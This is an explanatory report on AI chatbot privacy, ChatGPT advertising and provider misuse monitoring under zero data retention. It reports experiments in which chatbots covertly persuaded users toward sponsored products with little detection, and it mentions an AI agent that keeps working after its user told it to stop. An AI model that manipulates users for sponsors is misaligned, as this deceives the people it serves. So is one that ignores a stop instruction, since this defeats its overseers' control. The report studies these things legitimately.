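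Christakis recommends a clear notice in the interface that includes the storage period for reviewed chats. He also suggests that providers notify users, where feasible, when they send a conversation for review, or give users a log of the kinds of access that occurred. OpenAI says it already logs all human access to user content, so much of the necessary information should exist. Providers would need exceptions for cases where a notice could warn a criminal about an investigation, but not for cases where a contractor is rating the tone of a reply.

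### What an employer can see

An Enterprise account protects the organisation more than the employee. According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, an administrator may be able to open, export, audit, keep and delete a user's conversations and uploaded files. This applies to managed Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers accounts, subject to the organisation's settings and local law. The administrator may also choose to share the data with OpenAI for training. The user may have no say in that decision, whereas someone with a free account can opt out.

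In an Enterprise workspace, only an owner can create credentials for the most sensitive compliance tools, so not everyone in the IT department has access. Employers have legitimate uses for these tools. A bank may have to keep records of its staff's communications, and a hospital needs to be able to investigate if someone pastes a patient's file into the wrong place.

Eligible Enterprise customers can retrieve even temporary chats for 30 days through the Compliance API, a tool for exporting workspace records, even if the workspace keeps other chats for a different period. If an employee uses a temporary chat to ask about a pregnancy or a grievance, the chat won't appear in her own history, but her employer can still obtain it during that time.

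Small firms used to have a different rule. Until May 2026, OpenAI stated on its privacy page for organisations that only end users could view their conversations and that each user controlled whether to keep them. On 28 May, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, recorded a new version, which let workspace administrators view, access, export and delete users' conversations and control how long OpenAI kept workspace data. The old text matches what OpenAI had said in 2025 about ChatGPT Team, now called Business, so the change probably applied to that tier.

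The same revision lets OpenAI keep deleted conversations beyond 30 days when "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people from harm, as well as when the law requires it. Previously, a legal requirement was the only exception. In July, ConductAtlas recorded another edit, which changed a statement that administrators "control" retention to one that they "can control" it.

The product may not offer everything that the new policy allows. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* says that colleagues cannot automatically see each other's chats, that usage statistics do not reveal transcripts, and that a Business workspace has no data export. This could be consistent with the policy if administrators have a contractual right to the conversations but no simple way to read them. Employees would be unwise to rely on that limitation, since OpenAI could remove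 it without changing the terms again.

OpenAI advises people to use a personal account for anything unrelated to work. A Free account with training turned off is enough for a private medical question, as long as the employee signs up with a personal email address.

### One medical letter in four accounts

Suppose a patient pastes the text of a medical letter into ChatGPT on 1 January 2027, and OpenAI's rules have not changed since late 2026. She does not rate the answer, no classifier flags the chat and no court intervenes. In the Enterprise case, the employer has chosen the shortest retention period available, 90 days, starting on the day she pastes the letter.

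| Account | If she deletes the chat that evening | If nobody deletes it | Who could have read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, training on | Gone by 31 January, but a de-identified training copy may remain with no end date | No end date | OpenAI's staff and contractors, including those improving the model |
| Plus, training off | Gone by 31 January | No end date | OpenAI's staff and contractors, for abuse, support or legal reasons only |
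| Enterprise, 90-day retention | Gone from OpenAI by 31 January, but the employer may have exported a copy | Leaves the workspace on 1 April and OpenAI's systems by 1 May | Her employer, and OpenAI's staff under the business contract |
| Ordinary API account | Gone from OpenAI's logs by 31 January | Also 31 January | OpenAI's staff investigating abuse, and the developer whose app she used |

The later Enterprise date comes from adding the 30 days OpenAI has for deletion to the 90-day minimum. Both periods appear in OpenAI's listing on the workplace messaging service Slack.

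The API date follows from OpenAI's usual 30-day limit, but the wording that ConductAtlas reproduces exempts certain features, some of which store data for longer if the developer chooses. The developer may also keep its own copy of the letter for years, and the patient would have to read the app's privacy policy to find out.

The free account in this example looks worse than the paid one only because the patient left training on. If she had turned it off, her letter would have had the same dates and the same potential readers as the Plus subscriber's. If she had used a temporary chat in her free account, the copy should be gone by 31 January even if she forgot about it. In a temporary Gemini chat, Google's 72-hour retention period would end on 4 January.

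### The New York Times preservation order

In 2025, a court order temporarily overrode this kind of timetable. The New York Times and other plaintiffs were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence, so they asked the court to make OpenAI preserve it, including chats that users had deleted. Someone who deleted a chat on 1 June 2025 would have expected it to be gone by 1 July, but the order required OpenAI to keep it.

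The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and ordinary API traffic, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Enterprise and Edu accounts were exempt, as were API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI was a party to the lawsuit, which it calls baseless, so its account of the plaintiffs' motives is partisan, but it had little reason to misstate which customers the order affected.

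The order covered some commercial accounts as well as consumer ones, although the two are usually treated differently. A small firm on Team had a commercial contract and a promise that OpenAI would not train on its data, but OpenAI still had to preserve its chats, as it did for free users and for Pro subscribers paying $200 a month. Opting out of training did not exempt a user's chats, because the order concerned storage.

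Enterprise and ZDR customers were exempt from the order for different reasons. At a hearing on 27 May, the magistrate judge clarified that the order excluded Enterprise, but another judge could decide differently. ZDR customers had more durable protection because OpenAI had no stored prompts or answers to preserve.

OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the company said it still held a limited set of user data from April to September because the plaintiffs continued to demand it. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain. OpenAI stored the retained data separately, and only a small legal and security team could access it.

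The plaintiffs also asked to examine older conversations, first 1.4 billion and later a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). Unlike the preservation order, this demand distinguished between consumer and business contracts. It covered consumer chats but not Business, Enterprise, Edu or the API, so the small firms affected by the order were exempt.

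OpenAI offered to search the sample of 20 million chats for any that might contain text from the newspaper's articles and give the plaintiffs only those, but the plaintiffs refused. OpenAI asked the court to reject their demand for the whole sample, and meanwhile began removing names, passwords and other identifying details from all the chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the de-identified sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

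The newspaper's outside lawyers and technical consultants could then examine the chats but had to keep them confidential. The people who wrote the chats had no part in the lawsuit, and some of the chats were three years old. OpenAI still had them because it keeps a chat by default until the user deletes it. Users who had deleted their chats before the preservation order probably had little or nothing in the sample.

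### Storing less, or storing it unreadably

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for conversations about health and other sensitive subjects. It would strictly limit storage, rule out training and advertising, keep the conversation separate from the user's other personalisation, and minimise human review. It would also use encryption, so that protection would depend partly on technical limits on what the provider can do. Existing temporary chats offer some of these protections, but only if the provider keeps its promises and no court orders it to do otherwise. He also argues that how long conversations are stored should not depend on whether the user allows training on them, as it does at Anthropic.

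OpenAI announced a similar goal in November 2025, during the dispute over the 20 million chats. It said it was developing client-side encryption, which scrambles messages on the user's device, and that this would help make conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI. A model has to process the words to answer them, so a stored chat is much easier to protect this way than one in progress. OpenAI also planned to detect safety problems with fully automated systems, which would pass only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which tiers would get the encryption.

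## What do advertisements change for users of free and low-cost tiers?

OpenAI uses conversations on ChatGPT's ad-supported tiers, Free and Go, to choose which advertisements to show users. Outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland, it can generally also use past chats and saved memories unless the user changes a setting. OpenAI doesn't give the conversations to advertisers. An early audit found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers.

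### Who sees ads

OpenAI began showing ads to American users on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it offered them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. An ad usually appears in a labelled box below an answer. Another format, which OpenAI announced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), shows an advertiser's images while ChatGPT generates a picture.

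Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts have no ads, according to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. It relies on the age users give and on a prediction based on their habits and the topics they discuss, so it will probably miss some teenagers.

Temporary chats have no ads, and OpenAI promises not to place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. The promise was slightly broader in January, when OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health". By October, some health and financial companies could advertise, though not near personal health conversations. That could allow an ad below a general question about vitamins. OpenAI had also planned to test ads only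 on signed-in adults, but it now shows some to people who use ChatGPT without an account.

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that sensitive conversations can be hard to recognise. For example, someone who asks for alcohol-free party drinks may be recovering from an addiction without mentioning it.

How often people see ads depends on what they ask. Evertune, a company that tracks brands in AI answers, ran more than 401,000 prompts in May and June for its report *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*. The prompts covered 12 categories in which brands compete, so they were probably more commercial than ordinary prompts. An academic audit by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations, or fewer than 3 per 100.

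The audit described in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* used 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial groups. Accounts representing lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income, so they would be roughly two-thirds lower in a neighbourhood where that income was $50,000 higher. The researchers could not tell why. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversations.

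### From a question to an ad

Suppose a Free user asks ChatGPT which tent to buy for a week in Scotland. Companies that sell tents have already given OpenAI their ads, along with "context hints", which describe the conversations where their products might be relevant.

OpenAI's ad system finds ads that might fit a conversation by turning it into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A language model in the ad system also interprets the chat and suggests ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The model considers several turns of the conversation, as Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, so if a user mentions that she is travelling with two children and later asks about tents, the earlier remark could affect which tent ad she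 sees.

The remaining ads compete in an auction. Advertisers can pay for each view or each click, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* recommends a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In a typical auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

For example, a luxury tent maker might bid $5 with a relevance score of 0.5, while a family camping shop bids $3 with a score of 0.9. Multiplying each bid by its relevance score gives the shop 2.7 and the tent maker 2.5, so the shop wins and pays about $2.78. Weighting bids by relevance means the highest bidder doesn't always win, though OpenAI hasn't published its exact formula.

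The model that writes the answer does not normally see the ad. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) found that ChatGPT sometimes recommended a competitor of the company whose ad appeared below the answer. Adblock Plus makes an ad blocker, so it had little reason to make ChatGPT's answers look independent of the ads.

### When past chats count

Published accounts disagree about whether OpenAI uses past chats to choose ads, mostly because they describe different dates and regions. In January 2026, OpenAI planned to show ads based on "your current conversation". When ads launched in the United States in February, it was also matching them to past chats and earlier interactions with ads, according to its post *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Teixeira's *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas, also reported the use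 of chat history when ads reached Brazil in August.

Later that month, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that earlier chats did not affect ads, "at least not yet", and that users would have to opt in before OpenAI personalised their ads. This matches the rules OpenAI had just written for Europe. According to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI's European privacy policy allows generic ads based on the current chat, location, time of day and device type without consent, but requires consent for personalised ads, which can use past chats.

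In October, OpenAI still described personalised ads as "not initially available" in the EEA and Switzerland. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that personalisation is on by default where OpenAI offers it. A Free user in the US who discussed moving house in March could therefore see a related ad in June, even when asking about something else.

Users can turn off ad personalisation under Ads controls, and OpenAI will then choose ads using only the current chat and basic details such as general location. They can also keep personalisation on but exclude past chats and memories. If they delete their ad history and the interests OpenAI has inferred, OpenAI stops using that data for ads and removes it from its servers within 30 days. None of this stops the ads or turns off model training, which has a separate setting.

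### What advertisers learn

OpenAI promises never to sell user data to advertisers. It gives them totals for views, clicks and conversions (purchases or other actions that follow an ad), but not users' chats, memories, names or email addresses. If a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only those messages.

Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers don't see the search queries OpenAI's system writes to match their ads. Withholding these queries protects users but also makes it harder for anyone outside OpenAI to check how the matching works.

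An advertiser may still learn something about a user who clicks its ad. OpenAI allows advertisers to add tracking tags to their links, so a furniture shop could write ads for people moving out after a break-up and give those links their own tag. The shop could then guess that a visitor who used one of those links was going through a break-up, and attach that guess to her name if she bought a sofa. The guess would sometimes be wrong, because context hints do not guarantee where an ad appears.

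Under its American privacy policy, OpenAI also receives information from advertisers about users' purchases. Advertisers can also install OpenAI's measurement pixel, code that sends OpenAI data about visits to their websites. Zoltan's website PrivacyAffairs tested American telehealth sites and found that the pixel sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. So OpenAI can receive data about visits to health pages even though it keeps ads away from personal health conversations.

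OpenAI also shares some information with marketing partners. A spokesperson said this could include cookie or device identifiers, but not conversations. OpenAI has since signed deals that let advertisers bid for unused ChatGPT ad space through two outside companies, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

Some people object to OpenAI itself using their chats for advertising, even if it keeps those chats from advertisers. Senator Markey's office (2026) raised this concern in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, less than a week after the January announcement. Many people told ChatGPT about their families and health before it had any ads, and probably didn't expect OpenAI to use those conversations to choose which ads to show them.

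### Two ways to avoid ads

A ChatGPT user in the United States can avoid ads by paying $20 a month for Plus. A Go subscriber who upgrades pays an extra $12 a month, or $144 a year.

Free users can switch to an option called Ads-Free, which costs nothing but allows fewer messages and removes some tools, such as image generation and deep research. OpenAI's help page doesn't give the size of the message reduction. The reduction may matter more now than at the launch, because the ordinary Free tier has since gained unlimited text chats.

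Free users can turn off ads with Ads-Free, but Go subscribers, who pay OpenAI $96 a year, can't use it unless they go back to the Free tier. Users on either tier can still have a single conversation without ads by using a temporary chat.

OpenAI has promised always to offer an ad-free paid tier, but it has not promised that all its current ad-free tiers will stay ad-free. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, noted that the company had not ruled out ads on other paid tiers. In Europe, where the law limits how companies can charge people to avoid tracking, OpenAI's privacy policy also lists a restricted option that has no ads and costs nothing.

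### Meta and the other assistants

Unlike OpenAI, Meta shows no ads in Meta AI chats but uses what people type or say there to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram. Zoltan found no setting that stops this, though Meta excludes topics it lists as sensitive and does not use chats this way in the EU, Britain or South Korea. People can keep their WhatsApp chats with Meta AI from being used for ads by not linking WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts.

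Meta's advertising system is harder for users to notice than ChatGPT's, and they have less control over it. A ChatGPT user who sees a tent ad below a question about tents can easily guess why it is there, but a Meta AI user who asks about tents and sees a tent ad on Instagram the next day may never make the connection.

The table gives the position on 6 December 2026, as Zoltan reported it.

| Assistant | Ads in the assistant? | What the company can use to choose ads |
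|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | Yes | Current chat; past chats and memories if personalised |
| Meta AI | No, but chats affect ads on Facebook and Instagram | Typed and spoken chats, except listed sensitive topics |
| Microsoft Copilot, signed in without Microsoft 365 | Yes | Current chat; chat history, memories and other Microsoft data if personalised |
| Google AI Mode and AI Overviews | Yes | The search; the user's Google ad profile if personalised |
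| Gemini app | No | Gemini chats not used for ads by default |
| Grok | Announced, but no launch found | Not known |
| Perplexity | No, phased out in late 2025 | None |
| Claude | No | None |

Google may soon change its position on ads in the Gemini app. In January it said it had no current plans for them, according to Fortune (2026), but Zoltan cites a report from 1 December that Google was hiring someone to add them. In August 2025, xAI promised advertisers paid placement in Grok.

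Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, and used Super Bowl advertising to criticize plans for ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic could change this policy, as it changed its policy on training on consumer chats in 2025. But breaking this promise would probably lose it more trust because it has publicized the promise so heavily.

### What happens when the chatbot does the selling

Ads would influence users much more inside an answer than below it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent ebook readers to choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

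Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others used a chatbot running one of five leading models. The chatbot either showed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or had instructions to persuade people to choose them. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with people who noticed no bias counted as zero.

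| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book compared with the search page, while position alone made little difference. A warning and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce persuasion's effect. This suggests that labels would be a weak safeguard if a company let sponsors influence its chatbot's recommendations.

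The stakes were low, since only about a third of participants preferred their book to a $1 bonus. People might be more careful when choosing a flight or a mortgage. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they weren't systematically worse than the others. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

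An earlier experiment also found that people often miss ads inside answers. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a chatbot worked products into its replies, on average almost eight times per conversation. In the groups shown ads, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown a "sponsored" icon did not notice it.

Models will usually favour a sponsor if their operator asks them to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with instructions that gently favoured a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. According to the marketing company Goodie, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. A company could therefore make its chatbot favour sponsors without training a new model, though the test doesn't show that any company does.

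Users who suspect a problem can defend themselves quite easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the work of Wu and colleagues on 12 models and tested several short requests that a user could add to a prompt. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But most people who faced persuasion in the book experiment did not notice any bias, so they would have had no reason to add such a request.

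### Will ad revenue change the answers?

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Its ads run on separate systems, and advertisers cannot shape or rank the responses. OpenAI also says it doesn't try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. In March 2026, it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures.

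Critics doubt that these promises will hold under commercial pressure. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* predicts that OpenAI will adopt more sophisticated ads, because the most effective ads are those people don't recognise as ads. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) notes that Altman once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling". OpenAI's ad revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days.

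The evidence so far supports OpenAI's claim about its current ads. The 2026 audit found the ads clearly separate from the answers, and a system designed to please sponsors would be unlikely to recommend their competitors. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its promise, because people who stop trusting ChatGPT may cancel their subscriptions.

Even with separate systems, OpenAI has an incentive to get people to read more answers, because some advertisers pay per view. It could train ChatGPT to ask more follow-up questions or bring up shopping more often, without any advertiser influencing an answer. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that users can't check for subtle changes because they have no access to the training process.

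Outside researchers could test whether ChatGPT favours sponsors. They could ask it the same product questions every week and see whether it recommends a brand more often after the brand starts buying ads, compared with similar brands that don't advertise. If ChatGPT recommended many brands more often after they started advertising and less often after they stopped, OpenAI's promise would look doubtful.

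The best test for broader effects would be to randomly give some Free users an ad-free version with the same model and limits, then publish any differences in conversation length and the number of products mentioned. Only OpenAI could easily do this. It would also need to compare versions of the model over time, because training that made ChatGPT more commercial could affect both groups. An independent auditor could check the privacy promises by tracing what the ad system, the pixel and the marketing partners send and receive.

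## Are enterprise customers monitored less for misuse?

OpenAI and Anthropic store most business traffic for some time, so they can check it for misuse much as they check consumer chats. The main exception is customers with zero data retention (ZDR). A provider that stores nothing can check each request as it arrives, but it can't look for patterns across a month of requests. In 2026 both companies introduced systems that search for such patterns in records the customer holds. These systems restore much of the automated monitoring but leave most of the human investigation to the customer.

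### What ZDR removes

A provider can check for misuse by having a safety classifier score a request while the model is answering it, or by having software or staff review stored conversations later. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the classifier can still run, but most of the later review is no longer possible.

The second check matters because some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed separately. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could come from a student or one of the company's own engineers, but together they might suggest that someone is planning a break-in.

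Stolen accounts are even harder to spot. If someone steals a hospital's API key, the secret code that identifies its software to the provider, the thief's requests appear to come from a trusted customer. Anthropic has seen people use compromised accounts to attack the accounts' owners, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across requests, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the company's August risk report. A customer who insists on ZDR for privacy may therefore give up some of its own protection.

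Providers also want to catch mistakes by AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop. The customer would want to know about this even though nobody has misused the model.

### The arithmetic of ten requests

A simple calculation shows how much a provider can gain by looking at requests together. Take a kind of request that a misuser is twice as likely to send as an ordinary user. One such request doubles the odds that an account belongs to a misuser. If ten of them are independent, meaning that each adds fresh evidence, the effects multiply:

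new odds = old odds × 2¹⁰ = old odds × 1,024

The ten requests together raise the odds about a thousandfold, but a system that checks each request and then discards it never detects more than a doubling.

But misusers are rare. If 1 account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser, a single suspicious request raises the chance that the sender is a misuser to about 1 in 50,000, and all ten raise it only to about 1%. A service with a million accounts would have 10 misusers. If misusers always sent all ten requests and ordinary users had a 50% chance of sending each one, flagging every account that sent all ten would catch the 10 misusers along with about 977 innocent customers.

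Someone then has to tell the 10 from the 977, usually by reading what they wrote. If the provider automatically suspended every flagged account, about 99 out of 100 suspensions would be wrong.

Seeing twenty such requests from one account would raise the estimated chance of misuse to about 91%. If the account sent one every three days, a provider that kept records for 30 days would see only ten at a time, while one that kept them for 60 days would see all twenty. This is an argument for storing conversations longer.

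However, a user's requests are rarely independent. A security engineer who asks one question about a software flaw will probably ask nine more, so her ten questions are much weaker evidence of misuse than the calculation suggests. A provider that ignored this would flag many people doing legitimate work.

### OpenAI's six arrangements

In late November 2026, OpenAI listed six arrangements for API customers in its developer documentation. By default, it keeps the usual 30-day abuse-monitoring logs.

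The second arrangement, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customers' prompts and the model's answers out of those logs. Developers can still have OpenAI store files or conversations for later use.

ZDR keeps the same content out of the logs and also turns off storage in the main text features, even if the developer's software is set to use it. But some features can't work without storage, so ZDR doesn't cover uploaded files, saved conversations, large batches of requests or fine-tuning, which trains a customised version of a model. If a ZDR customer uses one of these, OpenAI may keep the data. Some of the features that ZDR does cover also store data briefly. OpenAI holds audio replies for an hour and can hold, for up to 24 hours, encrypted data that speeds up repeated prompts.

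The fourth arrangement is ZDR with Private Safety Processing (PSP), OpenAI's new system for monitoring across requests. The customer keeps the records in its own storage, and OpenAI's automated systems analyse them there or retrieve them for analysis.

OpenAI can impose the last two arrangements on customers who already have ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, also uses PSP. Under it, OpenAI stores the content itself in encrypted logs, which its staff can't review unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It uses Safety Retention only when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

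| OpenAI arrangement | Storage of prompts and answers for misuse checks | When OpenAI's staff may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Default logs | OpenAI, usually up to 30 days | To investigate misuse, among other reasons |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None | Only images flagged as suspected child abuse |
| ZDR | None | Only images flagged as suspected child abuse |
| ZDR with PSP | The customer | Flagged images, and anything the customer shares |
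| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI, encrypted | Flagged images, and when the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | When a classifier flags the content |

OpenAI has to notify a customer in writing before it makes a model ineligible for ZDR, but a bank that relies on ZDR could still have to let OpenAI store its data to use the next model. OpenAI's policy is therefore closer to Anthropic's than it first appears. Anthropic requires storage for a whole class of models, while OpenAI reserves the right to require it for particular customers.

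Customers need OpenAI's approval for either Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, and they must accept extra requirements. OpenAI tells them to ask its sales team whether they qualify. Customers also become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation or reporting the law requires. A customer that wants PSP must also set up its own storage.

To keep API data in a region outside the United States, such as Canada or Japan, a customer generally needs approval for one of these special arrangements. A Canadian company that only wants its data to stay in Canada may therefore be monitored less than an American company on the default terms.

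OpenAI makes one exception for all ZDR customers. It scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, and keeps any image that the classifier flags so that a person can check it. US law requires the company to report apparent cases. If the classifier flags an image by mistake, a reviewer could see a private medical photograph that a patient sent through a hospital's app.

Anthropic's ZDR also has gaps. It covers eligible APIs, products that use a business's own API key, and Claude Code on Enterprise plans. It doesn't cover Claude for Work (the chat service for organisations) or products still in testing, unless Anthropic agrees otherwise. Anthropic also keeps files that a customer uploads through the API until the customer deletes them. So a law firm might have ZDR for software it built on the API, while Anthropic stores its lawyers' chats in Claude for Work.

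### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. The company calls these Covered Models, its term for models whose abilities make misuse riskier. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as added on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as added on 9 November.

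The rule changed nothing for Free, Pro and Max users, because Anthropic was already storing their chats. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule affected only organisations with ZDR, including those that use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These organisations could keep ZDR for older models, but had to turn on storage in any workspace where they wanted to use the new ones.

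By default, Anthropic's staff can't read these records. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when the automated systems have flagged it, and each time they do, the access is logged in a way they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

In its August risk report, which Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. It went ahead because it considered storage "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks" that involve several requests. Companies don't often adopt policies they expect to drive away customers, so this is fairly good evidence that Anthropic believed its argument. It is weaker evidence that the argument was right, since the company didn't say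 how many attacks it would otherwise miss.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that some customers, including banks, healthcare providers and law firms, said they couldn't use the new models at all because storing proprietary data would violate privacy rules such as the GDPR. This overstates the legal problem, since the GDPR lets a supplier store personal data under a suitable contract, and many of these firms already keep data with cloud companies.

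The practical problems were more convincing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that starts storing data with a new supplier may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts with them. Some businesses also have strict rules about who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug safety reports. Even a careful, well-trained reviewer at Anthropic might have no right to read them.

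On 19 August, OpenAI previewed PSP as a way to keep offering ZDR on its most advanced models, and pointed out that other providers had begun to require storage. Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September.

Anthropic also made an exception that let eligible organisations use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until EFS was ready, and it later added Fable 5.2. The exception covers an organisation's internal business applications, although some companies that build products on Claude can extend it to their business customers. Anthropic can withdraw it at any time, including in response to misuse.

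This exception is hard to reconcile with the August risk report. If storage was essential in August, some customers spent the autumn using a very capable model without an essential protection. Choosing customers whose staff were unlikely to misuse the model, as Anthropic might say it did, would reduce the risk from dishonest employees but do less about stolen accounts, which were one of its main reasons for the rule.

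Commercial pressure probably played a part. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers and held discussions with a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. The storage policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use the same class of models.

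### Who holds the records and who investigates?

EFS and PSP work in similar ways. Suppose a bank employee sends a request to Claude with EFS turned on. A real-time classifier checks the request and the model answers it. The bank then keeps the prompt and the answer in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this stored traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials.

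If the system finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. This contains no prompts or answers, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The bank's security team can load it into its usual monitoring software, look up the conversations in the bank's own records and decide what happened. Nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations, and the company doesn't use them to train models or classifiers.

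PSP differs mainly in what the provider learns. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to take action against the account. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal and choose to share some of the content. In its September announcement, Anthropic said that flags under EFS would go directly to the customer, but did not say what Anthropic itself would learn or when it would suspend an account.

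| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
| Who controls the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations | No conversations, if the customer chooses automated review | The category and severity of an alert |
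| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement |

The EFS column includes "if it chooses" because customers turn on each part separately. A company could keep the records in its own cloud account but allow Anthropic's reviewers to read flagged conversations. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data.

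Amazon and Google operate the safeguards themselves for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service. Customer data stays on the cloud company's systems, so Anthropic is further removed from these customers than from those who buy directly.

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 24 November 2026 EFS had entered public beta, a test open to customers before the final release. Support for Microsoft's cloud was still to come. Customers have to apply, and Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that applying does not guarantee access. In early December, Anthropic was still letting some organisations use Fable with ordinary ZDR.

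OpenAI had planned to start rolling out PSP in September and to publish a technical white paper. By late November, its documentation listed PSP alongside the other arrangements, linked to a setup guide, and referred customers to an appendix of the white paper for details of Private Retention. The documentation doesn't show how many customers use PSP.

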